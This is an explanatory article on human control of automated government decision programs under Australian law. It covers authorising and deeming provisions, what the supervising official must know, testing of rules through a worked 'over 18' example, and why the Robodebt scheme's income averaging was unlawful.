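# Human control of automated decision programs in Australian law

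## How a computer program comes to make a government decision

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of a computer system to make all or part of an administrative decision, such as working out a pension rate, granting a visa or registering a business name. Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs began using ADM in 1994, according to *iDecide* (Perry, 2019), a speech by a Federal Court judge to immigration lawyers. In 2001 the federal Parliament added a section to social security law that lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (Attorney-General's Department, 2024), a consultation paper on reforming ADM, counted 46 instances of federal legislation that authorise it, in areas including migration, biosecurity, aged care and veterans' entitlements.

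Lawyers can call a section of this kind an authorising provision. It typically lets a named official, often a minister or a secretary (the public servant who heads a department), arrange for the program. Many such provisions also place the program under the official's control (the control requirement) and treat its decisions as the official's own (the deeming rule). A decision can therefore legally be the official's even when nobody looked at the case. Parliament's reasons for enacting these provisions depend on what counts as a decision and who may make one.

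### Decisions and the people who hold the power to make them

Australian law separates administrative powers from legislative ones. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025), which drafts federal bills, gives deciding an application and appointing someone to an office as examples of administrative powers, and making a set of rules as an example of a legislative one. In administrative law, "decision" has a fairly narrow meaning. In *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond* (1990) the High Court held that a decision, under the main federal statute on court challenges, is something final or operative and determinative. A conclusion that an official reaches along the way generally does not count unless the Act being applied provides for it separately and it resolves a substantive issue. For example, an officer handling a licence application may find that the applicant has the right qualification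 and an old conviction, but the decision is the grant or refusal of the licence. "Administrative action" is a wider term that also covers steps such as investigating a matter or conducting a hearing.

Parliament gives each power to a particular person or body. The Australian Government Solicitor (2022), the federal government's own legal practice, says the usual recipients include the holder of an existing office, such as a minister or a secretary, and an office or body that Parliament creates for the purpose. No minister can personally decide every visa application, so the power has to pass to others. The Solicitor's briefing, *Delegations, Authorisations and the Carltona Principle*, cites the starting rule against this, *delegatus non potest delegare* (a delegate may not delegate the power to another). If the holder has abdicated the power to someone else, that person's exercise of it is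 invalid.

The maxim does not apply where the statute allows others to exercise the power, and the briefing describes three ways a statute can do this. First, it may expressly allow the power to be delegated. Clayton Utz's *Express power of delegation* gives the example of section 496 of the Migration Act, which lets the minister delegate any of the minister's powers under the Act "to a person" by signed writing. The delegate remains subject to the minister's directions. Second, a statute may expressly let the holder of a power authorise others to act. Third, a power to authorise may be implied. Under the Carltona principle, named after an English wartime case, officers may act on a minister's behalf because the courts accept that Parliament cannot have expected a busy minister to do everything in person.

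### Why a program needs authority of its own

Perry argued against treating a program as one more delegate. On this view, an implied power that covers a properly authorised officer does not automatically cover a machine, and neither does a power to delegate to a human decision-maker. The argument rests on the principle of legality, under which the State needs a positive legal justification for any action that affects people's rights. If an agency uses a system to make all or part of a decision, the law must authorise that use, and the authority should be transparent and express.

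A judge's speech is not legally binding, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a practice guide for federal agencies, takes a similar position. Agencies have to identify legislative authority both for the decision and for automating it, and the authorisation should nominate a position, such as the secretary of the department, with ultimate responsibility. However, the Attorney-General's Department sees no need for legislation to automate general office functions, such as allocating letters in a ministerial correspondence system.

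Section 495A of the Migration Act is an example of express authority. It lets the minister have programs make any decision that falls to the minister under the Act, and it puts those programs "under the Minister's control", in the words that Perry quotes. The next subsection is a deeming rule, which attributes the program's decisions to the minister. Without such a rule it would be hard to say who had decided. Perry considered the programmer, the policy maker, the human decision-maker and the computer itself, and doubted whether "delegation" was the right word for something that may never act independently of its programmer or its agency. A deeming rule settles the question by declaring an answer, but it relies on what Perry called "highly artificial constructs", and Perry expected the courts to have to work out what these mean.

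Deeming a program's decision to be an official's may also make it easier to challenge in court. Section 75(v) of the Constitution secures court review of what federal officers do, and the courts have taken it to concern formally appointed natural persons. In *Addressing Disconnection*, a 2021 law review article on the gaps between automation and administrative law, Huggins notes that this makes a decision with no such person behind it awkward to challenge under section 75(v). A deeming rule formally attributes the decision to a person, even though a program made it.

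### Programs that decide, recommend or gather facts

A program makes the whole decision when its output takes effect on the applicant without an official reviewing it first. The Attorney-General's Department mentions business name registration, airport SmartGates and drone noise certificates as decisions that agencies automate or could automate. Drones have many operators, and the system can approve low-risk applications for noise certificates automatically.

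At the other end, a program only gathers facts. In the department's example, a computer extracts relevant data from a system without analysing it, and an official reviews the data and makes the decision. Programs that recommend lie in between, and the department's examples vary in how much the official does. In one, the computer analyses data and offers prompts, and the official does a separate analysis before deciding. In another, the computer prepares a proposed decision and the official checks its work before signing. In a third, the computer recommends a result and the official signs with little or no analysis. The last two would look the same on the file. A program can also make part of a decision, by settling the factual or objective elements and leaving the discretionary elements to a person.

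The form of the arrangement therefore does not reliably show who is really deciding. Huggins describes a spectrum from partial to full automation and warns of officials who "rubber stamp" what the system produces. People trust automated logic, are short of time, and find pre-processed data convenient, so tools that agencies intend only as support tend to operate as if they were fully automated. Only close scrutiny of the individual case shows how much the human contributed. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts a system as ADM if it effectively replaces the human decision, but not if it merely aids one.

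From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that programs make alone and the kinds that programs "substantially and directly" inform, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026). This duty to disclose does not give an agency authority to automate decisions.

### Fixed criteria and evaluative decisions

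Most federal automated decision-making uses rules-based programs, which apply pre-set "if this, then that" rules. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a hypothetical law that requires an agency to approve a payment if the applicant is over 18. The program reads the applicant's age from the identity documents and either approves the payment or does not. Anyone who knows the rules and the input can predict the output.

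A learning system finds its own rules in data. Suppose the law requires a payment if it is for a charitable purpose. A tick box on a form can't settle that, so the agency might train a program on earlier applications and officials' decisions on them, then use it to infer whether a new application meets the test. Such a system can handle more factors and messier facts, but it also learns any errors in its training data, such as officials' past misreading of "charitable". Even its programmers may be unable to explain why it reached a particular result. Most authorising provisions simply use the term "computer program". The new privacy rules use the same term, and MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making* reports that it has its ordinary meaning there and covers both kinds of system.

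The type of legal test is a separate question from the type of program. Some tests have fixed criteria that allow only one answer on given facts. Others require an evaluative decision, which involves a discretion, a judgment or a state of mind. Perry's two examples from migration law are whether a person is "of good character" and whether a person is a "danger to the Australian community". The Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies to look for provisions under which the decision-maker "may" act, standards such as "fit and proper person" or "the public interest", and requirements that the decision-maker first be satisfied of something. In all of these, the facts alone do not determine the result, because the decision-maker has to choose how much weight to give each factor.

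A rules-based program is much better suited to the over-18 test than to the good-character test. If a programmer reduces good character to a list of convictions, the program applies the list to everyone, including people whose circumstances the discretion was meant to accommodate. Lawyers call this fettering a discretion, and it can make the decision invalid. For that reason, the Administrative Review Council, a federal advisory body, concluded in 2004 that systems that make decisions, rather than help someone make them, are generally suitable only for non-discretionary decisions. The courts have not yet made clear whether a person must exercise every discretion personally, so the Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to get independent external legal advice before automating discretions.

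Parliament can avoid this difficulty by replacing a test that requires judgment with strict criteria. Perry wanted such amendments scrutinised carefully because they may make decision-making more efficient but its results arbitrary. Parliament can also authorise programs to make evaluative decisions, as a 2026 disability insurance bill proposed.

### Merits review and judicial review

Merits review is reconsideration of the decision itself. The first reviewer is usually a more senior officer of the same agency, and the next is the Administrative Review Tribunal. Each asks what the correct or preferable decision is. A decision is "correct" if there is one right answer and "preferable" if there are several. The tribunal's predecessor, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, described this as taking "a fresh look" at the facts, law and policy (*About the AAT*). The reviewer can replace the decision,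 so an applicant can win without proving that anyone broke the law. Carney observes that Australia relies more on merits review than on the courts or preventive controls, and that all three have failed in welfare automation disputes around the world. In February 2026 Parliament widened the circumstances in which the tribunal may decide on the papers, without a hearing (Hall & Wilcox, *No hearing?*, 2026).

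In judicial review, a court decides only whether the decision was lawful. It may find, for example, that the official ignored something the Act required them to consider, but it does not remake the decision on its merits, so a harsh but lawful decision stands. Unlike a reviewer, a court can decide conclusively what a statute means, but only when there is a real dispute. The High Court held in 1921 that it has no jurisdiction to advise on the law in the abstract. Huggins points out that an agency therefore cannot ask a court whether its reading of an Act is right before building that reading into a program. It finds out only if someone sues after the program has begun to affect people.

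### Four points at which a human can enter

People can take part in an automated process by designing and testing the program, deciding individual cases, handling cases the program refers to them, or correcting results afterwards. The following sections compare eight cases by the stages at which a person was involved and what that person could do at each stage.

Design comes first and affects the most decisions. Programmers, who seldom have legal training, turn the statute into instructions with fixed meanings. A mistake is repeated in every case it affects. Perry cites an error in a Colorado benefits system that led to hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. The work continues after launch because the law changes. Huggins cites a count showing that Parliament amended the Social Security Act about once a month on average between 2013 and 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman therefore asks for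 teams that combine IT, legal, policy and service-delivery staff, and for testing, verification of the rules and continuing monitoring. If a program decides alone, design is the only stage at which the named official can exercise control before the decision takes effect.

A person who decides each case appears to have the most control, since nothing happens until they act. How much control they really have depends on their time and information, and on whether they can depart from the program's recommendation.

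Human referral is a compromise between these two. The program decides ordinary cases and sends the others to an official before any decision. The Attorney-General's Department suggests that the program might refer cases whose facts do not fit squarely within its rules, or might make only favourable decisions and refer every possible refusal. The department has doubts about using the second approach everywhere, because where the law leaves no discretion, the official must also refuse, and the applicant waits longer for the same answer.

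Many Acts give officials a substitution power to replace an automated decision with their own, but most provisions on automated decision-making do not oblige anyone to use it when an error comes to light. If the agency does not correct the error, the person affected has to seek merits review or go to court. Robodebt, the unlawful automated welfare-debt scheme of the 2010s, showed how much harm can build up before complaints stop a program. People may not even know that a program made the decision, because an agency can disclose this in legislation or on its website, where, as the Attorney-General's Department concedes, the public does not typically look.

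## What the supervising official must know and check

When a program decides alone, the named official never sees the case. Any control the official has depends on what they know about the program and how they check it, and the authorising provisions contain very little about either.

### What the statutes require

Australian statutes do not appear to require the controlling official to be technically literate. In *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, Jobberns and Guihot (2024) identified 35 federal Acts that let computers make decisions (the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances) and found that the vast majority share a two-part form. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act is typical. The first part lets the Secretary arrange for the use of computer programs "under the Secretary's control", and the second deems the programs' decisions to be the Secretary's.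 Neither part mentions qualifications, training, or a duty to test or inspect the programs.

A few Acts depart from this form. Under the two child support Acts, the Secretary arranges for the program, but the Child Support Registrar, an employee of the Secretary's department, controls it. Since the person who arranges for a program need not be the one who controls it, control presumably means more than approving the program at the start. The Biosecurity Act, in the text on the Federal Register of Legislation (2021), lets the Director of Biosecurity determine which classes of people may use a program, but it sets no test of the Director's own skill.

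The substitution power comes closer to requiring knowledge. Section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953* (AustLII) lets the responsible minister or official replace a program's decision if satisfied that it is incorrect. An official can hardly judge that without knowing the health legislation and the facts of the case, but doesn't need to know anything about programming.

None of these provisions defines "control", and the parliamentary record offers little help. Jobberns and Guihot reviewed the speeches and debates behind the 35 Acts and found that most of the amendments passed with little or no debate. On a narrow reading, officials control a program if they can decide whether it runs and which rules it applies. Perry's doubt that a program ever acts independently of its agency gives this reading some support. On a broader reading, officials must also be able to find out whether the program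 is applying the Act correctly, since it is odd to claim control of a program whose mistakes nobody would notice. Jobberns and Guihot call the powers broad and, on their face, unfettered, and want Parliament to add audit and review. They would have less reason to ask for this if "control" already included audit and review.

The claim that officials need technical understanding comes from commentators, who mostly do not derive it from the word "control". Perry based it on people's tendency to trust computers, arguing that decision-makers and their legal advisers should take steps to understand how a system produced the material in front of them, because it may not be enough to assume that the result is correct. Sacher and Santow (2025) make the argument most fully in *Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government*, which the Human Technology Institute, a university research centre in Sydney,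 submitted to the Attorney-General's Department's consultation of the same name. They argue that automation succeeds only if public servants understand both the technical systems and the laws they administer, and they recommend that the government train staff to review automated decisions with that understanding.

This proposal concerns spending and training for the staff who review decisions. It does not interpret any statute or address the minister or secretary whom an Act names. The Commonwealth Ombudsman asks for less: that agencies assess what training staff need to use the system and then deliver it. Technical literacy is therefore not a requirement of Australian legislation, although a court might one day read some of it into "control".

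### Why an official has to answer for the program

McMillan (2007), in *Automated assistance to administrative decision-making*, a speech given as Commonwealth Ombudsman, based the case for human responsibility on how Parliament drafts statutes. Nearly all statutes give decisions to individual officers, who must make the decision, provide a statement of reasons if asked, and observe legal requirements such as a fair hearing. McMillan accepted that legislation can authorise a truly automated decision, but wanted the system in that case to identify an officer who bears ultimate responsibility. A tribunal cannot question a program about why it refused a claim, and a department cannot discipline it.

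A second reason is that a mistake in a program is repeated in every case it affects. When an officer misreads a rule, a colleague who reads it properly may notice the difference, but a program's wrong results are consistent and so look right. McMillan had seen the effects in the thousands of complaints the Ombudsman's office received each year. Badly programmed or outdated systems sent conflicting letters to the same address, merged information from unrelated files, and kept paying people long after their entitlement had ended. In the more serious cases, people lost financial support or were charged debts they did not owe. Some were not recorded as citizens or visa holders, which exposed them to immigration detention.

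People are not necessarily more accurate than programs. The Administrative Review Council, an advisory body whose 2004 report set out the first Australian principles on the subject, found that complex and frequently amended legislation, staff turnover and pressure of work made human error likely. McMillan likewise thought that complexity caused more complaints than incompetence did. The Department of Veterans' Affairs used a claims system that guided officers through more than 2,000 pages of legislation and 9,700 rules. The department estimated that 30% fewer officers were deciding 30% more claims, almost twice as many each as before, with more consistent results.

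When an automated system succeeds, fewer people work through cases by hand. Jobberns and Guihot warn that staff may then lose the skills and understanding they need to check the computer's recommendations. The Attorney-General's Department lists the same risk, along with a growing tendency to accept the program's answer by default. McMillan described officers who see no letter from a claimant in the system and believe that none came, even when someone has entered the data wrongly. The evidence for over-reliance is fairly good, since it includes an ombudsman's complaint files and the psychological research that Perry cites. The loss of skill is a plausible prediction, but none of these writers measured it. If it is right, an agency could meet every formal requirement of human control and have nobody left who would recognise a wrong answer.

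### From the 2004 principles to the 2025 guide

The Administrative Review Council wrote 27 best practice principles, meant to build five values into automated systems: lawfulness, procedural fairness, rationality, transparency and efficiency. *Computer says "no"* (Hogan-Doran, 2017), an article by a senior barrister, quotes the first four, which leave discretion to people. A system may help an officer exercise discretion, as long as it does not fetter them by steering them to a particular outcome. Any information it supplies for this purpose must accurately reflect the law and government policy.

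In 2007 four agencies turned the principles into a guide with a checklist of 120 questions for the people who design and run these systems. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, the information regulator and the Attorney-General's Department updated it in March 2025. The guide advises agencies but does not have the force of law. Senate committees still often rely on the 2004 report when they examine bills and regulations that would allow automation. The principles and guides describe a sequence of checks that starts with the statute and continues for as long as the program runs.

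Someone first has to turn the law into rules. According to Hogan-Doran, the usual rules-based system has a rule base, which holds the rules, an inference engine, which applies them to the facts, and a screen where the user answers questions. McMillan wanted people to be able to read and verify the rules by eye. Because the rules are separate from the inference engine, an official who could not understand the engine's code could still compare a readable rule with the section of the Act it is based on.

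McMillan also wanted each rule labelled with its source, because a system will mix rules from the statute with rules from policy manuals and office procedure. The statutory rules take priority, and an official who cannot tell the three apart may enforce an office habit as if it were law. The part of the agency responsible for the policy, the "policy owner", should verify that the statutory rules match the Act. The agency should also decide in advance how it will resolve any ambiguity found while drafting the rules. Hogan-Doran repeats the council's list of where mistakes tend to occur: provisions scattered through one Act or several, conditions that may be cumulative or alternative and have exceptions, terms that are hard to interpret, and discretions with unclear limits. Huggins adds that the rules should follow the courts' interpretation of the Act, since Australian courts do not defer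 to an agency's own.

McMillan recommended testing scenarios during design, in consultation with the Ombudsman and others, and building the system so that staff can check its rules and decisions manually. The 2025 guide adds trials with users to find out whether people with different abilities and circumstances can use the service. Testing has limits because, as Huggins notes, programmers generally aim to remove the most important bugs and do not expect to remove them all.

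The system also has to keep records that let someone else reconstruct a decision. McMillan said it should record who the decision-maker is, which delegation gives them the power, their findings of fact, the weight they gave to the evidence, and why they exercised a discretion one way and not the other. McMillan also said the audit trail should be in plain English and cover every step, including any changes to the records and the names of officers who opened them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman now asks that agencies be able to explain each decision to the person affected, an oversight body, a court or a tribunal.

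Audit and monitoring continue after launch. Agencies should have a way to find out how many people an error has affected and should correct it without waiting for complaints. This goes further than the typical two-part provision, which contains no duty to find or correct errors. The Ombudsman also wants decisions that could seriously harm someone to get more scrutiny than those whose effects are brief and easy to reverse, and wants agencies to plan beforehand how to fix errors in them.

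Finally, the agency needs to update the rules when legislation, policy or the courts' interpretation changes, but it also needs to keep the old ones. Perry pointed out that transitional arrangements may require the agency to apply the law as it stood at an earlier date, so a program may have to decide some claims in August under the rules that applied in June. The agency therefore needs to know which version of the rules it used for each decision.

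Outsiders can seldom tell whether an agency does any of this. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* reviewed the websites of 23 agencies with legislative authority to automate decisions. According to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, a trade press report on the review, only 17% disclosed that they automated decisions, and none had published guidelines or policies on doing so.

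### A worked example: paying applicants "over 18"

Suppose an Act grants a payment to applicants who are "over 18", and an official has to check the program before it goes live. "Over 18" could mean from the eighteenth birthday, from the day after it, or from the nineteenth birthday. The agency's lawyers have to decide which meaning applies and whether age is measured on the date of the application or the date of the decision. Say they conclude that a person qualifies from the eighteenth birthday, with age measured on the day of the decision.

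The programmer, who has seen only the words of the Act, writes a rule that pays the applicant if their age in completed years is greater than 18. The program would give the right result for a 12-year-old and a 40-year-old, because the mistake affects only applicants aged 18. Before running the program, the official writes down the correct result for each test case, using 1 July 2026 as the date of the decision.

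| Date of birth | Age on 1 July 2026 | Correct result | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2008 | 17, turning 18 tomorrow | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1 July 2008 | 18 today | Pay | **Refuse** |
| 30 June 2008 | 18 since yesterday | Pay | **Refuse** |
| 2 July 2007 | 18, turning 19 tomorrow | Pay | **Refuse** |
| 1 July 2007 | 19 today | Pay | Pay |

The program wrongly refuses everybody between their eighteenth and nineteenth birthdays. Changing "greater than 18" to "18 or more" fixes this. But suppose the programmer, while making the correction, also starts calculating age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. The three cases that failed now come out right, but the applicant born on 2 July 2008 gets a payment a day early, because 2026 minus 2008 is 18. Someone born on the last day of that year would get it six months early. An official who reran only the failed cases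 would miss this, so the whole set has to be rerun after each change, however small.

The official will need to ask the lawyers about some cases. For example, a person born on 29 February 2008 has no birthday in 2026, so somebody must decide whether they turn 18 on 28 February or 1 March. Hogan-Doran quotes a former tribunal president, Garry Downes, who listed three basic problems with computers in decision-making: staff may enter the wrong data, they may enter the right data wrongly, or the computer may be incorrectly programmed. The table can reveal only the third problem. To find the first two, staff have to compare a sample of real decisions with the applicants' identity documents.

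The official needed a calendar, the legal meaning of "over 18", and the knowledge that mistakes in rules like this one tend to occur at the boundary. They did not read any code. Knowing where mistakes tend to occur is technical knowledge of a sort, but an official could learn it in an afternoon.

### Whether a department head can control a program

A rule about age is easy to test, but the veterans' system had 9,700 rules, and some of the departments McMillan listed employed more than 20,000 people. No secretary could personally verify a system of that size while running such a department, and few would understand the code. If control required personal verification, section 6A and its equivalents would be unworkable, which Parliament is unlikely to have intended.

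Officials can arguably control a program through skilled staff, just as they exercise most of their powers. Administrative law already accepts this for decisions, under the Carltona principle. Extending this idea to the supervision of a program is an argument by analogy, since the principle concerns who may exercise a power and not how closely a person must watch a machine. The analogy still seems sound to the extent that the people who check the program are officers who answer to the person the Act names.

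The reply works only if such people exist and have the right mix of skills. The mixed teams in the 2025 guide are meant to provide that mix, and Perry wanted lawyers involved in designing, maintaining and auditing the software. Even a mixed team can fail if each specialist approves only their own half, with the lawyers satisfied about the Act and the programmers satisfied that the code runs. Test cases help because both groups can use them. The lawyers supply the correct result for each case and the programmers run the case through the software, so neither group has to learn the other's trade.

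The Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies that these considerations still apply when they use an outside provider, and that they should get assurance that the contractor has met the legal requirements. A presentation at the University of Otago comparing New Zealand's delegation laws with Australia's migration provision quotes the stronger concern that an agency relying on an externally run algorithm might be surrendering its judgment and so settling its decision in advance.

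Skilled staff can't exercise control on the secretary's behalf if the secretary doesn't hear about problems. Sacher and Santow recommend that agencies encourage staff to report errors and patterns of complaints to senior officials, and that agencies monitor for errors themselves both before and after a program goes live. The secretary also needs to understand enough to ask who verified the rules and against which version of the Act, which tests failed, what has changed since the tests last ran, and how quickly the department could stop the program. A secretary who asks these questions and acts on the answers has a reasonable claim to be in control, even without being able to program. If nobody in the department could answer them, the secretary would not in practice have the control that the statute describes.

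### How learning systems change the answer

The worked example assumes a program with a written rule that can be wrong. A system that learns from past decisions has no line reading "greater than 18" that a lawyer could compare with the Act. A large number of numerical settings together determine whether it pays or refuses, and correct results for applicants aged 17 and 19 don't guarantee a correct result for a third applicant who differs in some other way. Jobberns and Guihot describe systems that use neural networks, a common type of learning system, as often impenetrable to review. The Administrative Review Council knew of neural networks in 2004, and it doubted whether even the rules-based expert systems of the time could easily give reasons for their decisions.

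Perry warned that a learning system might decide two identical cases differently if it had learned something in between, which would undermine the consistency that administrative law tries to achieve. This applies to systems that keep learning in use or that the agency retrains. If the agency freezes the system between updates, the risk arises at each update, when staff can at least check for it. Perry also passed on a criticism from biomedical research that some machine learning always makes a prediction and never returns "don't know" as an answer. An agency would have to build in a confidence threshold below which the program refers the case to a person.

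Sacher and Santow would let the government use artificial intelligence in administrative decisions only if the system meets three conditions. It must align with the underlying legislation before deployment and over time. Its outputs for common inputs must not change in undesirable ways over time. It must generate reasons or a technical explanation for the person affected, or enable a human decision-maker to do so. Staff can check the second condition by keeping a fixed set of applications with known correct results, running them through the system at regular intervals, and investigating any result that has changed. Sacher and Santow also want genuine human oversight of decisions that may adversely affect someone's legal rights.

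The statutory wording is the same for both kinds of program, so the legal answer on literacy does not change, but the practical answer does. Lawyers can no longer check the rules by reading them, so the team needs people who can measure how often the system is wrong and whether it is wrong more often for some groups than for others. The named official should then decide what error rate is tolerable, because that is a judgment about the Act and the people it affects. This question hardly arises with a rule about age, where the aim is to get every case right. To make the decision, the official will need to know enough statistics to understand the specialists' reports.

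An agency can also avoid the problem by not using neural networks. Hogan-Doran cites the roboticist Alan Winfield, who thought it might be impossible to explain their decisions and suggested using other methods, even though this would slow development. The delay is small for fixed criteria such as age or residence, because a rules-based program can apply them and staff can check each rule.

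## Social security law and the Robodebt scheme

Robodebt, the welfare-debt scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, used a rules-based program. Its central rule was a division that a lawyer could check by hand. Government lawyers checked it and warned in late 2014 that it might be inconsistent with social security legislation, but the scheme went ahead.

Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act, the authorising provision for social security decisions, was in force while Robodebt ran and appears in the official text for August 2019 (Federal Register of Legislation, *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999*, 2019). Whether it could have made the debts lawful depends on how far its authority extends.

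### What section 6A allows and leaves out

Section 6A(1) lets the Secretary use programs for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions under social security law. This covers grants, refusals, cancellations and payment rates. It also covers evaluative decisions, because the subsection does not distinguish them from decisions on fixed criteria. However, a program can decide only what the Secretary may decide, so the section does not expand the Secretary's powers.

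When Parliament enacted the same deeming rule for paid parental leave in 2010, the government explained that it would keep programs' decisions open to review. Jobberns and Guihot think that explanation is incomplete, because such provisions also supply the legal authority to automate. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal relied on section 6A for that authority in *Kampf* (2013), when it accepted as valid a program's decision that a claimant was not an Australian resident. A valid decision can still be corrected. In *Paoli* (2021), a program had cancelled a pension after the pensioner failed to answer computer-generated notices, but the tribunal found special circumstances and held that the automatic cancellation provision did not apply.

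Section 6A was added by a debt recovery law that received royal assent on 12 June 2001, according to the Attorney-General's Department. In the explanatory memorandum to the bill, the government argued that programs could effectively exercise many of the powers in social security law. It gave the example of a program that would deduct instalments from a debtor's payments, which it called cost-effective. In that example the debt already exists, whereas Robodebt automated the earlier and harder question of whether a person owed anything. Jobberns and Guihot found no discussion of section 6A in the second reading speeches or in the Senate.

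Section 6A does not require the Secretary to test the program or to tell people that a program decided their case. It also gives no power to substitute a new decision for the program's, so an official who notices a wrong result has to rely on a power elsewhere in the law to change it.

### How the formula spread

The same 2001 law put a nearly identical section into the family assistance legislation, and another law that year did the same for migration and citizenship. Parliament then reused the formula for superannuation contributions in 2003, consumer credit in 2009, business names in 2011 and child support in 2012.

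Estimates of how many such provisions exist depend on the method. The Attorney-General's Department reached its figure of 46 through a desktop review of Acts of Parliament. For their study in *Law, Technology and Humans*, Jobberns and Guihot searched the federal legislation register for phrases such as "use of computer programs", kept the provisions still in force, and listed 35. Five of these are export control orders, which are not Acts, and one Act appears twice, so the list contains 29 separate Acts. A phrase search can also miss provisions with other wording. The passports legislation, which refers to "methods (including technologies)", is not on the list. The department's figure is therefore the better guide to the number of Acts.

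Jobberns and Guihot scored how much Parliament had discussed each provision, from 1 (no discussion) through 2 (someone only restated or described the section) to 3 (some substantive discussion). Thirteen of the 29 Acts scored 1, eleven scored 2 and four scored 3. They found no record for the family assistance Act. They left parliamentary committees out of the study, so the scores may understate the scrutiny that some bills received.

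The debate on the 2012 child support bill scored 2. Senator Fifield told the Senate that there was "a gap in my knowledge" about what automated decision-making involved, and that he hoped to ask the minister about it at the next budget estimates hearings. The bill passed without amendment, and Jobberns and Guihot found no sign that anyone raised the matter at the hearings.

The four Acts that scored 3 all gained their provisions in 2017, after Robodebt had become a public controversy. Three of them concern veterans and military compensation, and in those Parliament barred programs from rejecting a claim for liability or deciding whether a person's employment contributed to an injury or disease. Jobberns and Guihot found no other limits of this kind.

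### What the Robodebt program did

The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and legislation, while the Department of Human Services ran Centrelink, which pays welfare benefits. Human Services staff devised the Robodebt scheme to find and recover overpayments to people who had under-reported their earnings. The scheme ran under several names, which Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, lists as successive versions of one program.

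The program compared the pay that employers had reported to the Australian Taxation Office for a person in a financial year with the earnings that person had declared to Centrelink. If the figures differed, it sent the person a letter directing them to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference, or simply agreed that the employer's figure was right, the program divided that figure evenly across the fortnights of the employment period the employer had stated, which was often the whole year.

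Centrelink payments fall when fortnightly income passes a set level. If a person's averaged income was above that level, the program treated them as overpaid and raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty. The department could then deduct money from their current payments, use debt collectors or take their tax refund.

Before Robodebt, Centrelink already matched its data with the tax office's, and it used a mismatch as a reason to examine a file. Its compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer read the file, contacted the person, and could require the employer to provide more specific payment information before anyone raised a debt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog post, reprints an overview by Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry. She describes how, under Robodebt,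 the tax office figure became the primary evidence of income and could support a debt without confirmation from the employer or the recipient.

The department passed the remaining checks on its calculations to the people it suspected, which the University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022) describes as a transfer of responsibility from Centrelink staff to ordinary citizens. Recipients had to reconstruct earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and managers told compliance officers to direct callers back to the website.

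The savings depended on keeping officials out of the process. In its 2015 pilots, the department had seen what happened when people did not reply, and only about 40% of recipients had made contact. Many of the debts were old, and letters went to addresses that people had left years earlier. Other people logged on and confirmed their annual income figure because it was correct, without being warned that the program would then average it. By 27 January 2017, the online system had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through it.

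### The averaging error

For example, a person might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, lose the job, and receive a benefit for the other 13. They correctly report no earnings while on the benefit. The employer reports A$13,000 to the tax office and gives the whole year as the employment period. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

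| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$13,000 in total |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 | A$13,000 in total |
| Correct reduction in benefit per fortnight | No benefit paid | A$0 | A$0 in total |
| Program's reduction per fortnight | No benefit paid | A$200 | A$2,600 in total |

The program finds a mismatch because the tax office has recorded A$13,000 of income and Centrelink has recorded none. It then averages the A$13,000 over 26 fortnights and calculates that the person earned A$500 in each fortnight on the benefit. At A$200 for each of those fortnights, the debt comes to A$2,600, or A$2,860 with the penalty. The person actually owes nothing. The A$500 average is wrong for every fortnight, although it adds up to the correct total for the year.

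Averaging works if earnings are steady and the employer's dates are exact. If the employer in this example had stated the 13 fortnights, the program would have assigned A$1,000 to each of them and no income to the rest. But people who need income support often have irregular work. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the Royal Commission, gives the example of students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. An official who tested the program only on someone with the same pay all year would have missed the error, which a single test with a seasonal worker would have exposed.

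### Why authority to automate could not help

The Social Security Act 1991 bases a person's entitlement on their actual income in each fortnight. This serves the payments' purpose of supporting people in fortnights when they earn little or nothing. An annual income total does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so it could not by itself prove an overpayment.

Deanna Amato's case in the Federal Court depended on this point. Centrelink had averaged Amato's income for the 2012 financial year over 26 fortnights, added a penalty and taken Amato's tax refund. Amato's submissions, published by Victoria Legal Aid, argued that the decision-maker did not properly evaluate the fortnightly earnings Amato had reported, and that the government could have asked the employer for information but did not. The government conceded in November 2019. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government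 loses robodebt case in Federal Court* quotes the orders, in which Justice Davies recorded that there was "no probative material before the decision-maker" to support the assumption of equal earnings. Both sides consented to the orders, so the court did not have to decide a contested argument on averaging.

Jobberns and Guihot write that Robodebt did not involve any of the authorising provisions in their study, which include section 6A. Relying on section 6A would not have made the debt decisions valid. The section lets a program make decisions that the Secretary may make and treats them as the Secretary's own, but the Secretary could not lawfully find that a person owed a debt without evidence of what they earned in the relevant fortnights. An official who did the same division by hand would have made the same invalid decision.

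Averaging would have needed a law that changed how the Act measures income. Because the debts went back years, that law would also have had to change retrospectively the basis on which people had received their payments. Holmes thought such a law would certainly have met parliamentary and public opposition.

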